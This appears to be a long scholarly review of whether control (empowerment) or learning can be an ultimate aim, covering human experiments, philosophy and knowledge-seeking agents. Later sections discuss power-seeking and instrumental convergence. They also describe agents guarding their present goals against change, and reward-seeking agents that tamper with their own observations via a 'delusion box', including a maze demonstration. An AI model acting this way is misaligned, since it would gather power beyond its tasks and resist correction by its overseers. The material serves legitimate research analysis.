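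The main rival explanation was that players are drawn to elements they have rarely used because they are uncertain what those elements will do. To compare the two explanations, the researchers paired each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead, and tested which scores predicted the choice. Players don't know in advance what each combination makes, so the researchers approximated players' guesses with neural networks trained on parts of the game, using word meanings learned from Wikipedia.

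The best model included both empowerment and uncertainty, with coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22. A one-unit advantage in the empowerment score thus multiplied the odds of a choice by about 1.46, and a one-unit advantage in uncertainty by about 1.25. Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used, partly because the game leaves these on the screen, but accounting for this did not weaken the effect of empowerment.

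A combination has to work before it can empower a player, so players who only wanted their next attempt to succeed would also seem to seek empowerment. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures with failures. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.08, which multiplies the odds by 1.08. This analysis used the game's true rules instead of the estimated guesses, so the two coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but the remaining effect is small. Players were also more likely to continue after making empowering elements, whereas success itself was associated with stopping.

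The researchers then built two smaller versions of the game with identical rules. Tiny Alchemy kept the familiar names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels had scrambled pictures and meaningless names such as "Vode".

| | Little Alchemy 2 | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 29,493 | 97 | 98 |
| Average number of attempts | 158 | 466 | 159 |
| Average number of elements | 51 | 89 | 28 |
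| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Without meaningful names, players no longer favoured empowering elements. This fits the idea that people want control but need some knowledge of the world to see where they can get it. It also fits the idea that people like to play with familiar, interesting things such as "human", which happen to lead to many other elements.

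A more serious problem is that empowering elements are also the best way to build a large collection. Comparing combinations that are equally likely to succeed rules out the possibility that players care only about the next attempt, but they may still be planning ahead to collect as many elements as they can. In the two smaller games, the researchers paid people for making new elements, so control was a means to money. People who played Tiny Alchemy for money still behaved much like the unpaid players of the original game, so we can't tell from players' choices alone whether they wanted control or what it would bring them.

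### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues studied people playing Crafter, the survival game that Ji and colleagues later used to train empowerment agents. They analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, each of whom played for up to 20 minutes and saw no goal or score. For comparison, they trained artificial agents to seek novelty, to seek varied states, or to unlock the game's achievements and stay healthy.

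Lidayan and colleagues calculated three quantities for each player. Entropy measured how varied the player's states were, information gain measured how new the player's experiences were, and empowerment measured how much the player's actions had determined what happened next. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain had no such consistent relationship with achievements. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest that seeking variety may be more useful early in exploration and seeking control more useful later.

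The correlation between empowerment and achievements is partly built into the measures. The researchers describe the achievements as marking all the meaningful changes that a player controls, so unlocking them gives a player more experience of control. The researchers also added up empowerment over all states, and counted actions that a player had never tried as giving little control. Players who simply tried more things would therefore tend to score higher.

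A high empowerment score is weak evidence that someone values control for its own sake. The artificial agents trained on achievements and health ended with more empowerment than the children, although their reward did not include control. They acquired control because it helped them get achievements and stay healthy.

Some of the children may have been doing the same. The researchers recorded what players said to themselves, and ten children talked enough to analyse. The larger the share of a child's remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", the more achievements the child unlocked per game (a correlation of 0.8). Ten children are too few to be sure, but this suggests that they made progress by pursuing one concrete goal after another. Most of the children and just over half of the adults had played Minecraft before, so they probably had some idea of what there was to do.

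### Predictable and random machines

A laboratory task can separate control from variety, which usually occur together in a game. A dimmer dial gives more control than an on-off switch because it offers many levels of brightness. If each turn set the brightness at random, the dial would still offer variety, but less control than the switch.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, used this idea with 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines that changed the size of stars. The first always produced the same size, the second produced a size that depended on the size of the slot, and the third produced sizes at random. Participants then had to make something new, such as an extra small star. The right choice was a new slot on the second machine, which offered both control and variety. Among the children, 46% chose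 it, as did 81% of the adults, compared with the one third that Yiu and colleagues expected by chance.

This shows that people can recognise and use a controllable machine, but not that they value control for its own sake, because they needed the machine for a task. The researchers came closer to testing that when they asked participants which machine they would keep. When the purpose was to "work to make new things", 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the machine with both control and variety. When the purpose was to have more things to play with, 31% of children and 59% of adults chose it, and both groups chose the random machine more often than before. The children's choices for play were spread almost evenly across the three machines.

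The children's preference for control disappeared in the condition where control had the least practical use. Adults still preferred control, although the phrase "more things to play with" may have made them think of a supply of toys instead of the pleasure of running the machine.

In a second experiment, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines that each varied both the size and the brightness of stars. On one machine, the slot determined the size and the brightness was random; the other did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. When asked about making things brighter, 71% and 88% chose the one that controlled brightness. People can therefore distinguish a feature they control from one they don't. But the experimenters specified which feature mattered, a judgement that designers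 of empowerment agents have had to make for their agents.

Experiments with infants provide better evidence that people like control itself, because experimenters can't give a three-month-old a task. Yiu and colleagues review studies from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, and the babies learned to kick to move it. In similar studies, babies moved a mobile or turned on lights by turning their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow. They kept doing this even after they stopped watching the result, except for a brief glance to check that it had worked. They also smiled and cooed when their actions reliably produced the effect, but not when it happened independently of what they did.

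A liking for moving mobiles can't explain that difference, because the mobile moved in both cases. Rovee-Collier concluded that control itself seemed to have become the reward. But babies may instead enjoy being able to predict what will happen, since a mobile they move themselves is also easier to predict. In a 2023 study, infants alternated between kicking and keeping still, as if comparing the results. The pauses made the mobile move less, so the infants were not just trying to keep it moving, but they might have been trying to understand it.

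### How much detail people want

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Is Worth Representing?* that people choose ways of representing the world that expand what they will be able to model and plan. They call this representational empowerment.

In one study, 70 adults tried to work out how some flasks affected each other. At each step, participants changed a property of one flask, such as its temperature, and chose to see the results on a scale with two, four or eight levels. Finer scales made more distinctions, but their readings were noisier. After exploring, participants had to bring certain properties to target values. They chose the medium scale 43% of the time, the fine one 38% and the coarse one 19%. Their use of the medium scale rose from 35% in the first task to 46% in the last, and those who used it more reached slightly more targets (a correlation of 0.24).

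Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than rules based on gaining information or on ordinary empowerment, but the improvement was small. A model of each person's general preferences and tendency to repeat the last choice beat random guessing by 928 units of log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts. Adding representational empowerment gained only about 12 more. When Dai and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 different sets of assumptions about how people updated their beliefs, the typical gain was close to zero.

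Even a large gain would not have shown that people value control for its own sake. Participants knew they would have to reach targets, so they could have valued a scale only because it helped them do so.

### What people pay to keep a decision

Neri and Rommeswinkel note in an experimental paper that economists have traditionally treated decision rights as valuable only for what they help people get. On this view, people should give up a decision whenever someone else's choice would serve them just as well. Managers who refuse to delegate might value control itself, but they might also think they would decide better, or dislike the risk of relying on someone else.

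Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. A participant called the principal has the right to make a decision and can delegate it to another participant, the agent. The experiment has two parts:

1. The principal states the least effort that the agent would have to put in for delegation to be acceptable. More effort means a better chance of success, so at this threshold the principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it.
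2. The experimenters turn each of these two options into a lottery with the same chances and payoffs. The principal then puts a money value on each lottery, with no decision to keep or give up.

If principals care only about the results, they should value the two lotteries equally. If they also value control, they will have demanded better results from delegation to make up for losing it. The lottery based on delegation will then be worth more to them, and

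value of control = value of the delegation lottery − value of the control lottery.

Suppose a principal is indifferent between keeping a decision, with a 50% chance of winning $100, and delegating it, with a 60% chance of winning $100. The principal values the same lotteries at $45 and $54 when no decision is attached to them, and is therefore giving up $9 to keep the decision. Dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because it affects the value of both lotteries. Confidence in one's own judgement can't explain it either, because both lotteries have known odds.

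Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants put a positive value on control. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the results for individuals "with remarkable accuracy". They also tested teams, which on average valued control as much as individuals did. In an exploratory analysis, teams that reached decisions smoothly valued it much less than individuals, often not measurably at all, while teams that disagreed valued it very highly. Disagreement seems unlikely to increase a pure liking for control, so the teams that disagreed may instead have been reluctant to waste the effort they had put into deciding.

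Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran versions of the experiment in France and Japan to find out why people value control. In one version, a computer program replaced the agent, so the principal had no power over another person and no reason to fear another person's interference. Any remaining value of control had to come from something else, such as wanting to rely on oneself. Participants in both countries valued control. Among the desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance, only the desire for self-reliance had a statistically significant effect.

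*On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, reports that people who valued control more also had a stronger preference for self-determination. When they stood to lose money, they also had a stronger preference for others not to interfere. Aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive.

Self-reliance differs from what empowerment measures. An obedient helper raises an agent's empowerment, but someone who wants to be self-reliant may prefer not to have one, even if they can then achieve less. The experiments therefore suggest that people intrinsically value making their own decisions, but not that they intrinsically value being able to bring about as much as possible.

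Some of the measured value might come from a reluctance to give up anything one has, rather than from valuing control. People often demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, and the principal starts out with the right to decide. One could test this by giving the right to the agent first and asking what the principal would pay for it.

### Acting as if one wanted control

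An agent acts as if it wanted control when its choices match those of an agent that maximises control. It wants control for its own sake only if it would still want it when control brings nothing else. The decision-right experiments are the closest test of this in adults, since they measure how much people pay for control beyond the profit they expect from it. In Little Alchemy 2 and Crafter, gaining control also brought its benefits, so players' choices don't show which of the two they wanted.

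Even the decision-right experiments remove only the profit people could make from control in the laboratory. People who have learned that keeping decisions usually benefits them may still keep them out of habit when it doesn't. Habit is less likely to explain the behavior of three-month-old babies, but evolution could have given them a liking for control because control helped their ancestors get food and avoid danger.

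An evolved liking for control would still be genuine. People probably evolved to like sweetness because sweet foods provide energy, yet they enjoy sweeteners that provide almost none. But the example also shows that evolution can make us want a sign of something useful instead of the thing itself. Babies who smile at a mobile may like seeing a quick response to their movements, and adults may like the feeling of being in charge, which they can get without having any control, for example by pressing a lift button they don't know is disconnected.

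Wanting some control is also different from wanting as much as possible. The children in Yiu and colleagues' study were as happy to play with a random machine as with a controllable one. Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *I'm the leader and I'm going to save the world*, collected players' accounts of video games and found that losing power was often a negative experience, but that some players valued it for what it added to the story. In Little Alchemy 2, the average player stopped after finding 51 of the 720 elements, and only nine of the 29,493 players found them all.

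## Can control be an ultimate aim?

People may like having some control for its own sake, but they want other things too. An agent whose only goal was complete controllability would want nothing else for its own sake. Philosophers call something a *final end* if an agent wants it for its own sake, and an *instrumental end* if the agent wants it as a means to something else. One goal can be both. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) gives the example of running two miles, which someone may do for their health, for pleasure, or for both. An *ultimate aim* is a final end to which everything else is a means.

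It takes separate arguments to establish whether an agent could have control as its ultimate aim, whether that aim would be coherent, and whether it would be worth having. An agent might have the aim even if it were incoherent, and the aim might be coherent but not worth having.

### Almost any goal is possible

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence, he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the ends are. An agent could use great intelligence to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

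On Bostrom's thesis, even a very intelligent agent might not come to want what is really worth doing. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If he was right, an agent could discover what is worth doing and still not be moved to do it. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be excellent at planning and still fail to grasp the relevant moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. His indifference may be irrational, but he could still plan his life around it with great skill.

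Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither rules out control as a goal, because a short formula can express it and an agent that wants control has a good reason to stay intelligent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal are physically possible. Ji and colleagues have trained simple agents whose only reward was an estimate of their control.

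The orthogonality thesis therefore implies that such an agent could exist, but it doesn't support the aim itself, because it applies equally to an agent that wants to count sand.

### Power after power

An agent that never stops acquiring power need not want it for its own sake. Thomas Hobbes described such behaviour in *Leviathan* (1651), attributing to all mankind a "restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He thought that people have no single final end and that happiness consists in moving from one desire to the next. People therefore want to enjoy what they desire now and also to secure the means of getting whatever they will desire later.

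Hobbes then explains why the desire for power has no natural limit. Some people hope for greater pleasures or cannot be content with moderate power. But Hobbes argues that even someone who could be content has to keep acquiring more, because otherwise they might lose the means to live well that they already have. Rivals are one source of this insecurity, since people can get what they want by killing or subduing others who want it. On this account, people seek power only for the sake of other things, and they would have less reason to keep seeking it if they felt completely safe.

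Bostrom gives a similar explanation of why artificial agents might acquire resources without limit. Suppose an agent's final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check the count, as long as each check made success slightly more certain and it had no better option. Cannell relied on this tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek similar means, which Bostrom calls *instrumental convergence*.

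As with the players of Little Alchemy 2, an agent's behaviour may therefore not show whether control is its ultimate aim until it has to give up control to get something else. The paperclip agent would give up all its power if that were the only way to make the last paperclip, while an agent that wanted only control would refuse.

### Options for the sake of options

Wanting only control looks incoherent because control is always the ability to bring something about, and we usually value an ability for what it lets us do. We want a key, for example, because we want to get into a room. An agent that wants only control would want the key to every room without wanting to enter any of them. One key might be useful for getting others, but the agent would then need a reason to want those.

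Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, considers a person whose goals are each only a means to the next. Such a life could keep someone busy, but Frankfurt argues that it could not fully satisfy them, because nothing in it would count as a genuine achievement. A similar regress arises for importance. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so we cannot tell whether anything is important until we know which differences are. Frankfurt concludes that the regress can stop only at something the person already cares about.

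This conclusion also gives the agent a defence, because if the agent cares about control itself, its reasons stop there, just as a music lover's may stop at music. The regress is a problem only for an agent that wants each piece of control solely for the sake of another. The regress shows that control cannot get all its value from further control, but it doesn't rule out wanting control as a final end.

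The remaining objection is that it is strange to treat a means as an ultimate aim. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness". *Preparing For Something That Never Happens* describes modern technology as a store of means that we can use for any end, and that we want all the more because we no longer know what ends to seek. These criticisms of a way of life may be correct, but they do not identify a contradiction in it.

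In an example from Schmidtz, Kate is a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career, and she eventually chooses to become a surgeon. Suppose instead that her only ultimate aim is to have as many careers open to her as possible, and that she starts with 20. A science degree would close four and open nine, so she takes it and has 25. Medical school would close 15 and open six, leaving her with 16, so she refuses. She would also refuse any other training that closed more careers than it opened, however much good she could do in the career it led to.

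Her refusal may not last, because waiting can close options too. Suppose she loses two careers each year as she gets older, while medical school would still leave her with 16. After four years she has 17 left. Another year of waiting would leave her with 15, one fewer than medical school would, so she enrols. Medicine itself plays no part in her decision.

When two choices leave the same number of careers open, Kate has no basis for preferring either. If evening classes in bookkeeping and welding would each open three careers, she might as well toss a coin. Any aim can produce ties, and a coin is a sensible way to settle them, but Kate has to treat too many choices as tied. A class in forgery would be as good as bookkeeping if it opened three careers, and better if it opened four.

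There are two replies on behalf of an agent like Kate. The first is that an option she never uses is still a real ability. Of two people who spend the evening reading at home, one with the door unlocked and the other locked in, only the first could have gone out. An agent whose goal is to have options achieves it by keeping them, even if it never uses them.

The other reply is that an agent can value exercising control as well as possessing it. This gives Kate a reason to act, but it doesn't determine what she should do. If she values only varied activity, she should train as a surgeon, leave for the merchant navy once she can operate, and leave that once she can navigate. If she values bringing about effects, surgery and forgery may again count equally. Together, the two replies show that control is coherent as an ultimate aim, but an agent with only that aim would be indifferent to nearly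 everything that makes one use of control better than another.

### A desire that needs other desires

Reginster (2007), in *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, argues that Friedrich Nietzsche's "will to power" is a desire for the activity of overcoming resistance. On this reading, it is not the philosophical precedent it appears to be for an agent that wants control above all. Someone who wants to dominate others would be pleased if they submitted without a struggle, but someone with a will to power would be disappointed by the lack of opposition.

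Reginster reaches this reading through an earlier philosopher, Arthur Schopenhauer, who asked why people feel bored after getting what they wanted. Schopenhauer answered that, besides wanting particular things, we want to have something to want. When we are thirsty, the lack of water hurts, and when we have drunk, we lose interest in water and need a new desire. We cannot satisfy all our desires and still have some left to pursue, so Schopenhauer thought that life swings between pain and boredom.

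Reginster points out that prisoners can be bored even though they badly want to get out, because there is nothing they can do about it. People also get bored with work that is too easy. So a bored person lacks a challenging activity, and Reginster takes the will to power to be the desire for one.

This desire has no content of its own. A strong opponent, for example, is an obstacle only to someone who wants to win. The will to power therefore requires a desire for something else, resistance to getting it, and success in overcoming that resistance. Once the person succeeds, the resistance is gone, and they need a new challenge. Reginster calls this the paradox of the will to power. The desire can still be satisfied, since a chess player can enjoy a hard game and win it, but the satisfaction never lasts.

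If Reginster is right, the will to power could not be anyone's only desire. It would also give a person no reason to want complete control and some reason to avoid it, because an agent that could bring about any reachable state on demand would meet no resistance within its world. The agent might make things harder for itself, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole, but golfers accept the rules because they want to play golf, which is a different aim from control. Salge and colleagues' "Greek gods", to whom every state offers the same control, have a related problem.

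Scholars disagree about what Nietzsche meant by the will to power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* quotes a note in which the will to power "can manifest itself only against resistances" and therefore seeks them, which fits Reginster's reading. But Nietzsche never published the note, and it also applies the idea to single-celled organisms. *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology* interprets the will to power as a theory of causal processes in general, not of desires. Reginster's argument about challenge can be sound even if it wasn't Nietzsche's.

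*The Paradox of the End* generalises the difficulty to all striving. If striving towards a goal makes our lives happy and meaningful, we lose something when we reach the goal, so we should both try and not try to succeed. Striving seemed to be a means but turns out to be the end. An agent that values exercising control therefore has a reason to keep finding new goals, and it has to care about them at least enough to try.

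Harry Frankfurt makes a related point in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*. As Reginster reports the argument, Frankfurt observes that final ends are useful, as well as the means to them, because we want things to care about. But they are useful in this way only if we care about them for their own sake. Someone who takes up gardening only to have something to care about won't have it until they care about the garden itself.

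This suggests a way for an agent to start with control and acquire other ends. Schmidtz explains how one can choose a final end for a further reason by distinguishing the reason for choosing an end from the reason for pursuing it. Kate chose medicine because she wanted a career. Once she had chosen it, she no longer needed to look for a career, and she could come to pursue medicine for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original goal a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because one achieves it by giving birth to other ends.

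Schmidtz also counts competence among the ends that people have without choosing them. We want to be good at what we do, and people set themselves trivial tasks for the pleasure of doing them well. The desire for competence could lead someone to take up the violin and then to love music. On this view, an initial end leads people to other ends and is then left behind. Schmidtz's main example is survival. People begin with a bare instinct to survive, but their commitment to survival weakens unless they find something to live for. Once they find it, survival becomes a means to it.

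One could say the same of control, but Schmidtz is describing people, who lose old desires and grow into new ones. A program with a fixed objective could keep seeking control even when it had nothing to use it for. According to Bostrom, it even has a reason to avoid acquiring other final ends, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. An agent that wanted only control would let itself come to love music only if this gave it more control. If it then loved music for its own sake, control would no longer be its ultimate aim.

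### The value of freedom in general

Control may still be valuable apart from what one does with it. Political philosophers have debated whether freedom is valuable in this way, and Ian Carter is the best-known defender of the view that it is. As Garnett explains, Carter distinguishes the *specific* value of a freedom, which comes from being free to do some particular thing such as practise a religion, from its *non-specific* value, which it has simply because it is a freedom. Carter argues that freedom has non-specific value, so someone who values it should care how much of it people have overall and not just which particular freedoms they have.

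One argument for this, similar to Kreps's account of flexibility, is that we don't know which of our freedoms will turn out to matter. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* cites Carter as one source of such arguments and defends its own version. The argument makes a good case for keeping options open, but something can have non-specific value without being a final end. Money, for example, is valuable whatever a person later decides to buy, but someone who would never buy anything would have little use for it. Similarly, an agent that knew exactly what it would want would not need the freedoms it valued only because it was uncertain.

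Freedom supports control as an ultimate aim only if it is valuable even when nobody is uncertain and nobody will use it. The two people reading at home are close to such a case. Many of us would prefer the evening with the unlocked door, even if we were sure we would stay in. Critics of Carter reply that the freedoms we care about in such cases are specific ones, such as being able to get out in a fire or visit a friend. On their view, freedom is a condition for doing certain valuable things and adds no value of its own. For example, a gift is worth more if the giver was free to keep it, but the freedom matters because it makes the act a gift.

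A fairer test would add an option that nobody could want, such as the ability to wiggle one toe in a slightly new way. If freedom has non-specific value that grows with every option, someone who gains this ability is slightly better off. That seems hard to believe, but a defender of Carter can reply that the gain is real and too small to notice. This reply works if freedom is one value among several, because such a tiny gain will hardly ever outweigh anything else. It fails if freedom is the only value, because enough new ways of wiggling toes would then be worth more than the freedom to choose one's work or friends. Robots that fill notebooks with random symbols to increase their empowerment raise the same problem.

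A person can also value freedom without wanting to maximise it. They may think we owe it to people not to lock them in, because people have purposes of their own, without thinking we should give everyone as many options as possible. This is a reason to respect the control other people already have. It gives an agent no reason to increase its own control, and it is a reason not to if doing so would reduce other people's.

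### Whether every action aims at control

A bolder argument would be that no agent can avoid aiming at control. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996), the philosopher David Velleman argued that action by its nature aims at conscious control of one's own behaviour. A belief aims at truth, so a guess that we don't try to get right is not a belief. Similarly, on Velleman's view, a movement that we don't try to bring under conscious control, such as a twitch, is not an action. His theory is a form of *constitutivism*, which tries to derive reasons for acting from what it is to be an agent.

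David Enoch replies in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) by imagining a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks the aim that is supposedly essential to agency. The shmagent is happy not to count as an agent when told that agents must aim at conscious control. Similarly, playing chess may require following its rules, but that doesn't give someone who would prefer a slightly different game a reason to play chess. Enoch concludes that we would first need a reason to be agents, and that the nature of agency can't provide one.

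Some constitutivists answer that agency is inescapable, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, and so is already an agent. Others think this concedes too much to Enoch. Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that both sides overestimate the objection because they misunderstand where the authority of agency's basic norm comes from, and that the norm does not depend on agency justifying itself. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018), accepts that there may be no reason to be an agent but argues that agency could still give reasons to those who are agents. On this view, a chess player has a reason to protect the king even if there was no reason to take up chess.

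The inescapability reply is weaker when people are deciding what to build than when they are deciding what to do. An engineer can't stop being an agent while designing a machine, but can choose what the machine will aim at. Bostrom allows for systems that plan extremely well but are so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. If Velleman is right, such a system might not be an agent, but it could still do most of what people fear or hope an agent would do.

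Even if Velleman were entirely right, his theory would do little to support complete controllability as a goal. Conscious control of one's own behaviour is much less than control of the world. A prisoner who deliberately sits down has conscious control of his behaviour, and so does Kate, whether she has 25 careers open to her or one. Silverstein mentions a separate objection to constitutivism along these lines, that the aim of action is too slim to tell us much about how to act. Velleman's theory would at most show that all agents seek control in this minimal sense, not that they have a reason to seek as much control as possible or to seek nothing else.

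### Control alongside other aims

Most of the objections lose their force once the agent wants something besides control. Suppose Kate still values each open career at one point but also thinks that being a surgeon would be worth ten. Medical school now scores 26, with 16 points for the careers it leaves open and ten for surgery, while staying undecided scores 25. She enrols, accepting the loss of nine careers for the sake of medicine. If surgery were worth only eight points, she would stay undecided, which might be reasonable for someone with so little enthusiasm for it. She can also turn down the class in forgery if she cares about honesty. Du and colleagues' copilot likewise worked best with only a small bonus for control.

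The refusal to use options, the indifference between good and bad uses, and the piling up of trivial options all count against control as the sole aim, but they give an agent with other aims no reason to stop valuing control. Reginster's argument requires other aims, because without them there is no resistance to overcome. It still raises a doubt about *complete* control for agents with other aims, but only if they value the struggle. A doctor who wants to cure a patient may enjoy a difficult case but would still prefer a cure that always works.

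A more sweeping claim is that freedom has no value beyond the particular things it makes possible. If this is true, control should not be a final end, even a minor one, although it could still be enormously useful. The case of the unlocked door is some evidence against the claim, since we still seem to prefer the evening with the door unlocked when we stipulate that there will be no fire and no visit. But this preference could be a habit, as it could be for people who pay to keep a decision, and imagining the case more carefully does not remove a habit.

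The case against control as the sole aim doesn't depend on whether control has some value of its own. An agent that wanted only control would be as willing to gain the power to spread a disease as the power to cure it if both opened the same number of futures, and would prefer the power to spread it if that opened more.

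## Can learning be an ultimate aim?

An agent with complete control would have to know what every action does in every state. A designer might therefore make learning itself the aim, and expect control to come with it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent with no teacher and no external reward, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the idea to partly random worlds.

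### Information gain

A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of worlds it might be in and gives each world ν a weight w(ν), its probability. In the most general version, the list contains every world that a computer program could simulate, and worlds with shorter programs start with more weight.

Suppose the agent acts and then observes *e*. If ν(e) is the probability of *e* in world ν, the agent expected *e* with probability ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e). It now changes each weight to w(ν) ν(e) / ξ(e), which is Bayes's rule. The utility of the observation is the drop in the entropy of the weights:

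u(e) = H(w before *e*) − H(w after *e*).

The agent follows the policy with the highest expected total utility up to its horizon. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) shows that the expected utility of the next observation equals Σ w(ν) D(ν‖ξ), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent therefore prefers actions whose results differ most from one possible world to another.

For example, an agent might think two worlds are equally likely. In one, pressing a button lights a lamp three times out of four, and in the other, one time out of four. After one press, whether or not the lamp lights, the agent is 75% sure which world it is in. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so it gains 0.19 bits of information.

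A single observation can also have negative utility. If the agent were already 90% sure of the first world and the lamp stayed dark, its confidence would fall to 75% and its uncertainty would rise from 0.47 to 0.81 bits. But it expects the lamp to light 70% of the time, which would make it more certain, so the press gains 0.07 bits on average. The expected gain is never negative, so the agent never has a reason to avoid evidence.

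### Why noise is worth nothing

Orseau's original agents sought surprise instead. One of them receives a utility of −log ξ(e), which is highest for the observations it considered least likely. This works in deterministic worlds, where each world on the list allows only one result, so an agent can be surprised only because it doesn't know which world it is in. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that in a random world, surprise can also come from noise, which this utility does not distinguish from the agent's ignorance.

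Suppose a badly tuned television shows one of 1,024 pictures at random each second. Every picture gives the agent 10 bits of surprise, however long it has been watching, while the button gives at most 1 bit. But if the pictures have the same probabilities in every world on the list, watching them leaves the weights unchanged, so the information gain is zero.

Aslanides tested this in a ten-by-ten maze with a source of noise next to the starting square. The surprise seekers stayed and watched the noise, while the agent that sought information gain explored normally. In another test, the only noise came from a dispenser that gave a reward on three steps out of four. The surprise seekers settled there and collected more reward than an agent that sought reward. Aslanides could not explain why the reward seeker did so badly, but the surprise seekers succeeded because the noise happened to come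 from the dispenser.

### What the agent is sure to learn

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report that knowledge-seeking agents are *strongly asymptotically optimal* in deterministic computable worlds. This means that, with probability 1,

V(agent's policy) − V(best policy) → 0

as time passes, where V is the utility that a policy can expect from the agent's present situation onwards. Aslanides states the same result for random worlds, but only for agents that seek information gain. Orseau and colleagues also prove that such an agent learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. By contrast, Leike and Hutter note that a reward-seeking Bayesian agent learns how well its own policy does but not, in general, what would have happened if it had acted differently.

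Adding up the agent's information gains shows why it learns so much. On average, they cannot total more than its initial uncertainty, so if that uncertainty is finite, the gain still available must shrink towards zero. Once no policy offers further information within the agent's horizon, the worlds it still gives weight to must agree about what each policy would lead to.

The result holds only if the true world is on the list, the horizon is of a suitable kind, and the agent has unlimited computing power. No computer can run the most general version exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a finite horizon, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on a nearly optimal policy, but nobody watching the program could tell when it had settled.

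The agent may also never find out which world it is in. Aslanides gives the example of a world where emeralds are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards. The agent cannot rule this out from observations made before Tuesday, and if the emeralds stay green that day, they could still turn blue on a later Tuesday.

The theorem also doesn't protect the agent from traps. It compares policies from the agent's current situation, so an agent locked in an empty room still meets the standard, because no policy could teach it anything more. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which makes sense because a trap would take away its chance to learn more later. But the agent needs some warning to avoid a trap, and unlabelled levers don't give any.

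### Agents that deceive their own senses

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its world, which the agent can program to replace its observations. They argued that a reward seeker would program the box to show the highest possible reward at every step. An agent with a goal that it checks by observation would make the box show that the goal had been achieved, and an agent that wants to predict correctly would make its observations trivially predictable.

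Aslanides built a simple version of this for a reward-seeking agent. One square of the maze changes the agent so that everything it observes afterwards counts as maximally rewarding. The agent searched for the dispenser until this square came within its six-step planning horizon, then went straight to the square and did nothing useful afterwards.

Ring and Orseau found that a knowledge seeker has no such reason to keep using the box. If it programs the box to show a lit lamp, it will see a lit lamp in every possible world and learn nothing. It would have gained 0.19 bits by pressing the real button. Processing an observation with a known program can remove information about the world but can't add any. The agent might use the box briefly to find out how it works, or as a filter that makes useful details easier to see. A surprise seeker would be less safe, because a box that added random noise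 could keep it surprised forever.

Empowerment also does badly on this test if it counts control over observations. A box that can show any of 1,024 pictures on command offers 10 bits of control at each step, so an agent that maximised its empowerment would have a strong reason to live inside the box. The notebook of random symbols raises the same problem. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids it because it already knows what it told the box to show.

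### Progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a reward for learning that does not require a list of all possible worlds. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he describes an agent that stores its history and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

reward = length of the history under the old encoding − length under the new one.

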